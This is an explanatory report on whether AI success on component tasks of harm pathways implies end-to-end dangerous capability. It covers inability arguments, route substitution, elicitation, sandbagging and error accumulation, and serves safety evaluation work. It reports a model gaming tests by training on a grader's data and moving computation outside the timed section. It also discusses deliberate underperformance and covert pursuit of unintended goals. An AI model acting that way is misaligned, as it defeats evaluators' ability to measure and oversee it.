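# Does success on component tasks add up to end-to-end harmful capability in AI systems?

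## Why dangerous capabilities are tested in pieces

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would cause severe harm, or help a person do it. AI developers and government institutes run these tests mainly on the most capable models. The tests usually cover cyberattacks, AI systems acting autonomously, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, defines the threshold for a dangerous capability as the level at which access to a model would significantly enhance an actor's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools.

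If a system is below the threshold, its developer can make an inability argument, which says the system is safe because it lacks a capability that the harm requires. Once the system crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer make that argument and has to rely on safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how evaluators test for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that serve as safe stand-ins for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to do them. If the model can do them, the developer holds back the release or stops training until it has dealt with the risk. If it can't, the working assumption is that the model is unlikely to have the dangerous capability. Much depends on this assumption, because a proxy task commonly covers only part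 of the harm.

### Reasons for splitting the pathway

A harm pathway is the ordered set of things an actor must accomplish to cause a given harm. A component task tests one piece of that pathway on its own. Evaluators have several reasons for preferring component tasks, and the most obvious is that carrying out the whole pathway may be a crime or cause a catastrophe. Nobody can ethically wait to see whether an amateur with an AI model builds a bioweapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that evaluators can instead check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen.

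That test is obviously far removed from the weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring this distance by scoring how similar a proxy is to the real task. Before anyone extended the findings to less similar tasks, proxies would have to predict results on similar ones, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data, which is a modest threshold for a decision about release.

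Dangerous capabilities are also tested in pieces to save time and money. An offensive cyber operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+* by Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that developers can finish a comparison on automated benchmarks within days, while tests of particular bottleneck skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulations of a whole threat are so demanding that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for each new model. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems, wanted its evaluation of autonomy risks to be cheap compared with training a frontier model, and still budgeted a few million dollars.

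Evaluators also test components because, when no model can complete a whole pathway, an end-to-end test gives every model a zero and doesn't show which is closest to succeeding. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a system can get 90% of a process right, fail at the last step and still score zero under pass-or-fail marking. In 2023, models normally failed to complete whole pathways. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave twelve tasks to agents, which are language models with tools that let them act on a computer. The agents completed only the easiest tasks but carried out many individual steps of the harder ones, so the evaluators marked some attempts "partially complete". The problem has since eased in computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute has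 reported a model completing whole simulated attacks in some runs, although *AgentCyberRange* (2026) still found agents far from reliable end to end.

Developers also want warning before a model reaches a threshold, since safeguards take time to build. The Frontier Model Forum observes that testing component skills and giving partial credit can provide this warning. Some developers set the pass mark low so that a model passes it some months, or some amount of training compute, before it reaches the level of concern. This works only if the lesser skills appear first and the gap leaves developers enough time to act, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet show that either condition holds.

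### A six-step intrusion

Computer intrusion is a convenient example because security professionals already describe it as a sequence. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, start from a seven-stage model by the defence company Lockheed Martin that runs from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". A simpler version has six steps. Suppose an intruder wants a company's customer records. The intruder must:

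1. survey the company's systems from outside;
2. find a flaw in one of them;
3. use the flaw to take control of one machine;
4. gain wider permissions from there;
5. move through the internal network to the machine that holds the records;
6. copy the records out before anyone stops it.

A component task for step 2 might give an AI a program with a planted flaw and ask it to find the flaw. Evaluators often use capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 of them to an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11, including four of the eight easy ones and one of the twelve hard ones. They aimed their tests at bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that are hardest for attackers. They identified these from records of real breaches, expert estimates of cost, and more than 12,000 attempts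 to use AI in cyberattacks.

Testing step 5 alone is harder because the AI must already be inside the network. The evaluator therefore starts it there with a working login, as if steps 1 to 4 had gone well. This starting point is a prepared state. Kinniment and colleagues also used prepared states. Their agents often failed to open accounts with online services, which would have ended many runs at the start, so the evaluators supplied the accounts for most tasks. In a task on deceptive email, they provided an email account and a debit card. This let them see how the agents handled the later steps, but it did not show whether the agents would have reached those steps unaided.

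A milestone is a point within a longer task where an evaluator can check partial progress. Here the AI starts at step 1, and the evaluator records whether it reaches milestones such as controlling the first machine and arriving at the machine with the records. End-to-end success means completing all six steps, or a simulation of them, in one continuous run without being given any intermediate results. An AI could pass six component tasks, each started from its own prepared state, without ever having reached a milestone beyond step 1 in a continuous run.

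All of these results depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and computing budget. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work that used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to raise scores on one security benchmark by up to twenty times. A failed test may therefore reflect a lack of effort by the tester, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats demonstrated performance as a lower bound on capability. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests a stricter check, in which testers do the task themselves, train the model on their demonstrations and see whether it still fails. Evaluators usually aim to match the effort of a motivated attacker, but a little more effort nearly always improves performance a little, and there is no agreed point at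 which to stop.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. To measure it, researchers give one group the model and another group only conventional resources such as the internet, then compare their success. They can do this for a single step or for much of the pathway. A model that greatly speeds up the search for flaws in step 2 might still add little to an intruder's chance of stealing the records.

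### Two inferences that run in opposite directions

An evaluator might conclude that an AI cannot carry out the intrusion because it fails every component task for step 4, or that a different AI can because it passes the component tasks for all six steps. These conclusions need different premises, but people often move from one to the other as if they needed the same ones.

If all six steps of the intrusion are necessary, a model that cannot do one of them cannot complete the whole intrusion. This argument from failure also requires elicitation good enough that failing a test means lacking the ability.

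The argument from success requires the converse, that C₁ to C₆ together imply W. This does not follow from each component being necessary. The evaluator must also show that the list is complete and that the AI can carry out each step starting from the result of its own previous step.

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* is a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The Institute argues that models which cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate autonomously, but it explicitly does not claim that passing them all would guarantee replication. Wrongly concluding that a model is safe because it failed the tasks can lead to the release of a dangerous model, whereas wrongly concluding that a model is dangerous because it passed them leads to needless restrictions on a useful one.

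### Whose ability is at stake

Whether an AI is capable enough to cause harm depends on who is carrying out the task. An AI acting alone has to manage all six steps and everything between them. A skilled user may need the AI only for step 2 and do the rest without it, in which case a strong score on that one component is enough to show most of the danger. A novice needs help with almost every step and may not be able to tell when the help is wrong.

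The score an evaluator should look at depends on the actor. Gekker and colleagues recommend scores on the complete task when the concern is an AI acting independently, and average scores on subtasks when the concern is an AI helping human attackers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks, requires that the AI not enable a person at one skill tier to do the proxy tasks as well as someone at a higher tier. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes expertise, money, equipment and access as rungs on a ladder. A state or a criminal group already has many of these, so the same model can enable one actor to cause the harm and leave another well short of it.

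### Five views, and what divides them

People who accept the same component results still disagree about what follows for the whole. Their positions come down to five:

- Failing a necessary part rules out the whole, so a well-chosen component test can support a claim of safety.
- Errors accumulate along a pathway, so the whole is harder than its parts.
- Joining the steps takes integration skills (planning, tracking what is known, passing results on, noticing errors and changing course) that component tasks do not measure.
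- Evaluators can calculate the chance of completing the whole from results on the parts.
- Only a test of the whole shows whether a system can do the whole.

Some of these positions are compatible. For example, an evaluator might trust component tests when a model fails them but insist on a full run when it passes. Current practice is also mixed. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines success rates on subtasks into an estimate of a model's ability to replicate itself, while Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is based on the observation that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to chain them together.

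Much of the disagreement is over whether agents correct their errors. An agent that misidentifies a piece of software in step 1 loses some time if it notices in step 3 and goes back, but if it never notices, all its later steps rely on the mistake.

The value of component tests also depends on whether integrating the components is a separate skill. The general ability that makes a model good at finding flaws might make it equally good at keeping track of a long operation, and component scores would then be evidence of both.

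Another source of dispute is route substitution, which means reaching the goal another way when one step is blocked, by skipping the step, replacing it, buying the result or delegating the work. For example, an intruder who cannot find a flaw may be able to buy a stolen password and skip steps 2 and 3. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators have some hope of anticipating the routes open to human attackers, but much less hope of anticipating those that an AI acting alone might find.

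The answer may also depend on whether a person or the model combines the component tasks. If a human integrator plans the operation and connects the pieces of work done by AI, the model's weakness at linking steps could be irrelevant.

Last, evaluators disagree about how closely simulations resemble the real world, and the differences can make a model look more or less capable than it would be in practice. A test network may have no defenders watching it, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a well-run trial with human participants removes obstacles that real attackers would face, such as obtaining materials or working out what to aim for. But real settings also allow approaches that no evaluator thought to test, so a model may do better outside the laboratory.

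## The case that failing a necessary part rules out the whole

If every route to a harm passes through step S, and a model cannot do S even when skilled testers try hard to make it succeed, then the model cannot cause the harm alone. This conclusion doesn't depend on how well the model does the other steps or whether it could join them together.

The argument is valid, so disagreement is about its premises. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, which rest on tests of the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, which rest on evidence that the model lacks a skill the developer assumes the action requires. Component tests support indirect arguments, whose main weakness is the assumption that the action requires that skill.

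Developers have good reason to want the argument anyway, because it spares them from having to show that their safeguards would withstand a determined attacker or that the model is well-behaved.

### AND gates and OR gates

Engineers use fault tree analysis to work out how a system could fail. They put the failure at the top of a diagram and work down to the events that could cause it, joining the events with gates. An AND gate opens only if every event beneath it happens, while an OR gate opens if at least one does. In a tree for a harm pathway, the harm goes at the top instead of a failure. The AI Security Institute built RepliBench from this kind of tree.

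As first drawn, the intrusion is one AND gate with six inputs:

W = C₁ AND C₂ AND C₃ AND C₄ AND C₅ AND C₆

If a model cannot find flaws, C₂ is false and so is W. Now let P stand for buying an employee's password, which replaces steps 2 and 3. The tree becomes:

W = C₁ AND (P OR (C₂ AND C₃)) AND C₄ AND C₅ AND C₆

C₂ is still false, but if P is true then the whole bracket is true, and W can be true as well. The model's test result is the same as before, yet it no longer rules out the intrusion. More routes make the problem worse:

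| Route to the records | What the intruder must do |
|---|---|
| Break in from outside | Steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
| Buy an ordinary employee's password | Step 1, the purchase, steps 4, 5 and 6 |
| Buy an administrator's password | Step 1, the purchase, steps 5 and 6 |
| Pay an employee to copy the records | Find and persuade the employee |

A step is necessary only if every route includes it. If breaking in from outside were the only route, all six steps would be necessary. But an attacker with the ordinary password can skip steps 2 and 3, one with the administrator's password can skip step 4, and one who pays an employee can skip the rest. A developer could still argue from what the model cannot do, but would have to show that it fails somewhere on every route, for example that it cannot exploit flaws and also cannot buy a password or recruit an employee.

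In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind held that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. If harm requires both (an AND gate), showing that Gemini lacked either one would be enough to rule it out.

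### The cyber template

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched one based on an inability argument, which it credits to Clymer and colleagues. In this sketch, the developer lists capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* then wrote out an inability argument in detail for cyberattacks, which earlier papers had not done.

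The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into smaller claims that test results can support. The level below the main claim consists of "risk models", each with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges as proxies for the real activity, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. A low score on either set should be enough to dismiss the risk, so the template in effect places finding and exploiting under an AND gate. But an attacker who buys details of a flaw only needs to exploit it, so a low score on finding flaws would not rule that attacker out.

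The template asks developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those requiring the least sophisticated capabilities, on the reasoning that an AI model that cannot enable these is unlikely to enable anything worse. This assumes that skill at easy attacks is a precondition for hard ones, and that attacks that are easy for people are also easy for AI models.

Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the template includes no tests for them. The developer watches for them after release, revises the safety case if any appear, and takes the model offline in an emergency. Even this inability argument therefore relies partly on monitoring, and the template includes the caveat that harm could come faster than anyone can respond. Some of its claims to completeness are also unsupported assumptions, and it describes uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for safety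 cases in AI.

### Six conditions

The argument from a failed component works only if:

- the step really is necessary for the harm;
- the tree includes every route;
- the component test is no harder than the real step;
- the testers elicited the model's best performance;
- the model was not sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming;
- nobody else supplies the missing step.

To check whether the harm in DeepMind's case required exceptional stealth, Barrett and colleagues looked for disasters that had happened without any. In two such disasters, a single change had passed through ordinary controls. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the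 market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was less than the $1 billion that the reviewers use as a mark of severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate harm by a model. But a misaligned model with the same access could make the same kind of change on purpose. The reviewers also found little support for DeepMind's premise. DeepMind had argued for it in a short passage, on the grounds that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

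The claim that a step is necessary is easier to defend when it follows from the definition of the harm. For example, nobody can steal records without obtaining them. The claim that an intruder must find a flaw is harder to defend, because it is a generalisation about how people have usually broken in.

### Route substitution

An intruder can sometimes skip a step. If a company keeps its customer records where any employee can open them, the intruder doesn't need wider permissions, so a model's failure at step 4 doesn't matter.

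Models have taken shortcuts that test designers didn't intend. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (its published account of the model's abilities and risks) describes two. In a forecasting task, the model found the data that the grader would use and trained on it. In a task that timed the training of a language model, it moved the computation outside the part being timed. Anthropic excluded these runs from the scores, which makes sense when measuring research skill. But the runs are relevant to an argument that a model is incapable of causing harm, because an attacker can use shortcuts that a test forbids.

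Changing the order of steps is less damaging to the argument, since the intruder still has to do them all. But it does undermine tests that begin from a prepared state. A model might fail to gain wider permissions from the first machine, where the evaluator placed it, and then succeed after moving to a less protected one. The evaluator would record that the model can't do step 4, when that is true only from the first machine.

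Buying a missing piece requires money and a seller instead of technical skill. A complete tree would therefore need branches for earning or stealing money and for dealing with suppliers, and each branch would need component tests.

Human helpers add more possible routes. The AI Security Institute found that models failed completely at faking the identity checks banks use, which is a serious barrier to using ordinary financial services "without human enablers". In the same tests, models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. A person willing to give a model money might also be willing to open an account for it.

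Evaluators can strengthen the argument by defining the step more broadly. "Gain access to the network by any means" is far more likely to be necessary than "find a flaw". But a test of a broader step has to cover more routes, which brings it closer to a test of the whole. At the extreme, "obtain the records by any means" is certainly necessary, but it describes the whole intrusion. Broadening the step therefore removes much of the saving in effort that made component tests attractive.

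### When a failed test shows inability

A model can fail a component test and still manage the real step if the test is harder than the step. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs, but no weapons background, to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol still had two, so none would have worked as written.

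However, the participants had only 16 hours, while an attacker with months could try a protocol and correct what went wrong. In another way the test was easier than reality, because even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out in a laboratory, as Anthropic points out. The result is therefore evidence against immediate success by a novice, but only weak evidence about what a patient group could do.

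Elicitation alone can decide whether a model passes a test. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic treats a 200-fold gain as equal to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold gain as equal to 40. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold gain with the standard software around the model, which fell short of the eight-hour mark, and a 427-fold gain with an experimental version, which passed the 40-hour mark. An attacker may also have better resources than the tester. The cyber template gives the example of a state that could train a model on a private database of software flaws.

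Sandbagging is a different problem, because more effort by the testers may not reveal what a model is hiding. In 2024 the template described it as very unlikely in the models of the time and less relevant to concerns about human misuse. It suggested training the model on examples of success to bring out hidden abilities, although this might not work if the examples were poor. The risk is more serious for DeepMind's argument, since a model capable of hiding its goals might also hide its abilities. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind did not prove the absence of sandbagging. They judged the tests moderate evidence that Gemini lacked exceptional stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked it in deployment.

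When people use the model, the developer has to show that the user and model together cannot complete a necessary step. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview gave limited help with novel chemical and biological weapons to people who could not otherwise develop them. Anthropic was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise.

The argument also goes out of date as models improve. Barrett and colleagues note that developers are working on many of the abilities whose absence DeepMind relied on, because those abilities make products more useful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's case, finds many objections that would defeat an inability argument that stood alone. It sees a strong case for dropping the inability argument and relying on safeguards.

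### What developers do once models pass

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. Earlier system cards used a set of research tasks to rule out such a speed-up, on the grounds that a model that failed them lacked abilities the speed-up would probably require.

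Mythos Preview reached the equivalent of eight hours of human work on all the tasks with open-ended scores, and 40 hours on two-thirds of them. Anthropic concluded that the task set "no longer provides evidence" that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic did not conclude that Mythos Preview was above the threshold, and turned to other kinds of evidence.

Anthropic's main reason was that, in daily use, the model did not seem close to being able to replace its researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic also checked whether overall progress had sped up, since AI could not have caused a speed-up if there was none. But Mythos Preview was above the previous trend, so this check, too, could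 not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI. It could not rule out that narrow abilities might greatly speed up research without replacing most staff, but thought this unlikely.

Anthropic acknowledges that its judgements increasingly rest on subjective evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had already argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company was right to release that earlier model, but that its process for deciding on releases "is breaking down".

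Later system cards follow a similar pattern. In July 2026, Anthropic again ruled out the research threshold for Claude Opus 5 because the model was not close to substituting for the company's staff. In June, Anthropic had decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". By September, Anthropic was describing that threshold as functionally replacing rare expert talent, and it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short. Replacing an expert is much harder to break into component tests than knowledge of a laboratory method.

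Component scores are still useful for comparing models. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not reach the research threshold because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This is reasonable if the judgement about Mythos 5 was correct and the tests still distinguish between models. Tests don't always rank models in the same order. Mythos Preview is generally stronger than Opus 4.6 but did worse at designing DNA that evades the screening used by DNA-synthesis companies. Tests can also become too easy to separate models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

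### Why a pass does not rule the harm in

Passing a test of S does not prove that a model can do the whole, but it does make that somewhat more probable, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. If every model capable of the whole would pass, then:

odds of W after a pass = odds of W before ÷ share of incapable models that pass

A pass multiplies the odds that a model is capable by five if one in five incapable models passes, but by only about 1.05 if 19 in 20 do. A test that nearly every new model passes is therefore almost useless for ruling capability in or out, because failures have become rare and a pass hardly changes the odds.

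A model can also pass two tests separately and still fail to do both tasks at once. Mythos Preview could design DNA sequences that assembled successfully or that evaded screening, but not sequences that reliably did both. Anthropic says a good result on a different test, which involves designing biological sequences with a desired function, is "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel ones.

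Developers nevertheless add safeguards before they have shown that a model is dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for help with biological weapons, so it released the model with the corresponding protections (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025). Such a precaution requires less evidence than a finding that the model could enable an attack.

OpenAI made both kinds of decision about computer security in 2026. Its safety framework has a High capability level and, above it, a Critical level. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex "very capable" at cybersecurity but below High, and in February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to reach High. *Cyber Safety* lists automated monitors among the extra safeguards for that model. In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. After gathering more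 evidence and running further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold.

The Critical level also has two alternative criteria. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or by planning and carrying out a novel attack end to end from only a broad goal. OpenAI would have to exclude both to rule the level out. The company's description of Astra matches the part about finding and exploiting flaws, which are steps 2 and 3 of the intrusion. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's highest level of concern about cyberattacks before anyone has shown that it can get from the first machine to the records.

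## The case that errors accumulate, so the whole is harder than its parts

An AI that passes a component test for every step of the intrusion still has to complete all six in a row, and each step is another chance to fail. The whole intrusion is therefore harder than any one step, and a long pathway is harder than a short one. How much harder depends mostly on what the agent can do after an error.

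### The product model

Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt. It completes two steps with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and n steps with:

probability of the whole = pⁿ

Each of the six steps in the intrusion consists of smaller actions. If the intrusion takes 32 actions in total, an agent with a 90% success rate on each action completes it about 3% of the time. An agent with a 95% success rate completes it 19% of the time, and one with a 99% success rate about 72% of the time.

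If three successive models scored 90%, 95% and 99% on component tests, their success on the whole task would rise from 3% to 19% to 72%, even though the gains on the components shrank from five points to four. Researchers often call abilities that seem to appear suddenly "emergent", but steady gains on the parts can look just as sudden when only a complete run earns credit. A developer who tested only the whole task might therefore see little warning until shortly before a model became dangerous.

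Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps, H, that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives about 7 steps when p is 90%, 14 when it is 95%, 69 when it is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. The gain from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a component test, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times as long.

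The same arithmetic makes it hard to predict end-to-end success from component scores. If an agent passes 49 out of 50 attempts at a step, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 89% to 99.95%. Over 32 such steps, its chance of completing the whole task could be anywhere from 3% to 98%.

The model treats all the steps as equally hard, but this is easy to fix by multiplying together each step's own probability. It also assumes a single route. An intruder with two independent routes, each with a 19% chance of working, has a 34% chance of getting through by at least one.

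A more serious problem is that component tests may measure the wrong p, the chance of success at each step. These tests start from a prepared state, which contains none of the unnoticed mistakes that an agent carries forward in a continuous run.

### Retries and recovery

Real agents often get a second try, in which case they fail a step only if both attempts fail. If the attempts are independent and each has a 95% chance of success, both fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The agent then succeeds at 99.75% of steps, and its chance of completing all 32 rises from 19% to about 92%.

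But a retry that fails for the same reason as the first attempt adds nothing. An agent that has misread the version of a piece of software may choose the same useless exploit again, and its chance stays at 19%. The agent also has to notice that it failed. If d is the share of failures that it notices, and r is the share of those that a retry puts right, then:

success at each step = p + (1 − p) × d × r

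An independent retry after every failure means that d is 1 and r is 0.95. If the agent notices only half of its failures, d falls to 0.5 and the benefit shrinks considerably:

| What happens after a failed step (95% success per attempt, 32 steps) | Chance of completing the whole |
|---|---|
| No retry | 19% |
| One retry that always fails for the same reason | 19% |
| One independent retry, but the agent notices only half its failures | 43% |
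| One independent retry after every failure | 92% |
| The same, with a 1% risk at each step that a defender ends the operation | 67% |

Some failures in an intrusion are obvious, such as an exploit that doesn't give the intruder access to the machine. Others go unnoticed at first. An intruder who guesses wrong about which machine holds the customer records might not find out until step 6.

When METR's researchers read through failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they found that newer models had become much better at adapting to mistakes than an older version of GPT-4, which had tended to repeat actions that didn't work. But agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information.

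Retries are most useful when success is easy to check. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure capability, METR cites results for AlphaCode, a system that writes programs. AlphaCode's accuracy rose from close to 0% on the first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. METR also cites work on tasks without an automatic checker, where common methods of choosing the best attempt stopped benefiting from more attempts after several hundred.

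An agent may produce a correct solution but fail to recognize it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a study of ten leading agents in which more attempts did not reliably help, partly because the agents could not tell which attempt had worked. An agent breaking into a computer has an advantage here, because gaining access shows that the exploit worked.

An agent also cannot retry after an irreversible step. If a defender notices the intruder and shuts down the network, the attempt is over, however well the agent corrects its own errors. With a 1% risk of this at each of 32 steps, even an agent that never makes a technical mistake succeeds only 72% of the time. Retries can increase the risk. If each attempt carries the same 1% risk and the agent needs five attempts per step, it makes 160 attempts and has only a 20% chance of staying unnoticed.

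An attacker can sometimes start again with a different target. If an agent has a 3% chance of success against one company and its attempts are independent, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once against 100 companies. A developer who saw the 3% figure might conclude that the model was nearly harmless. That conclusion would be more reasonable if the harm required one particular target, or if all the companies used the same defences and the agent failed against them for the same reason.

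Average scores can't show which of these situations applies. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, start from the standard formula for k independent attempts at one problem:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance of solving a problem within several attempts is calculated for each problem separately, and the results are then averaged. An agent with a 50% chance on every problem will solve about 88% of them within three attempts. An agent that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest also averages 50% per attempt, but it will still solve only half after more attempts. With many attempts, the result therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest problems.

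### Errors that lead to more errors

In the product model, an agent is as reliable at the end of a run as at the beginning. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

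All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until about turn 69. A component test of a single turn would therefore have greatly overestimated how long the model could continue without an error.

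Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns don't explain the decline. They considered whether the growing length of the conversation had confused the models or whether the models' own earlier mistakes had influenced them.

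To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the models' past answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models handled a long, correct history almost perfectly but did worse when it contained mistakes.

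Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of the Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could do 2,176, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432. These results from 2025 models suggest that a rising error rate is a weakness of some models that training can remove.

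The task is also much simpler than an intrusion, and Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Their measure of success gave no credit for correcting an earlier mistake, so the experiment shows how errors build up but not how well an agent might recover from them.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR measures a task's length by how long human experts take to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

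The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. In his model, the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and its 50% horizon is its half-life, T:

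success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. This is the product model with minutes in place of steps. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

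If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% ones, so agents were less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would suggest.

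In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the idea that the rate is constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, with an extra number k that allows the failure rate to change:

success on a task of length t = (1/2)^((t/T)ᵏ)

The failure rate stays constant during a task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% if k were 1. But it would complete only 74% of 15-minute tasks, compared with 84%.

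This is weaker evidence that agents recover from errors than it seemed, because METR's curve compares different tasks at different lengths. Ord himself had pointed out in a 2025 footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks could make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose the failure rate within each task is constant, and that at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of four hours and the other half have a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent will complete 45% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate across all tasks would then predict 20% for two-hour tasks, but the agent will complete 36%, because its remaining successes are nearly all on the easier tasks.

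Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the horizon curve alone cannot show whether an agent's failure rate stays constant, falls or rises during a task, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the single long run is more likely to succeed, and if it rises, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed.

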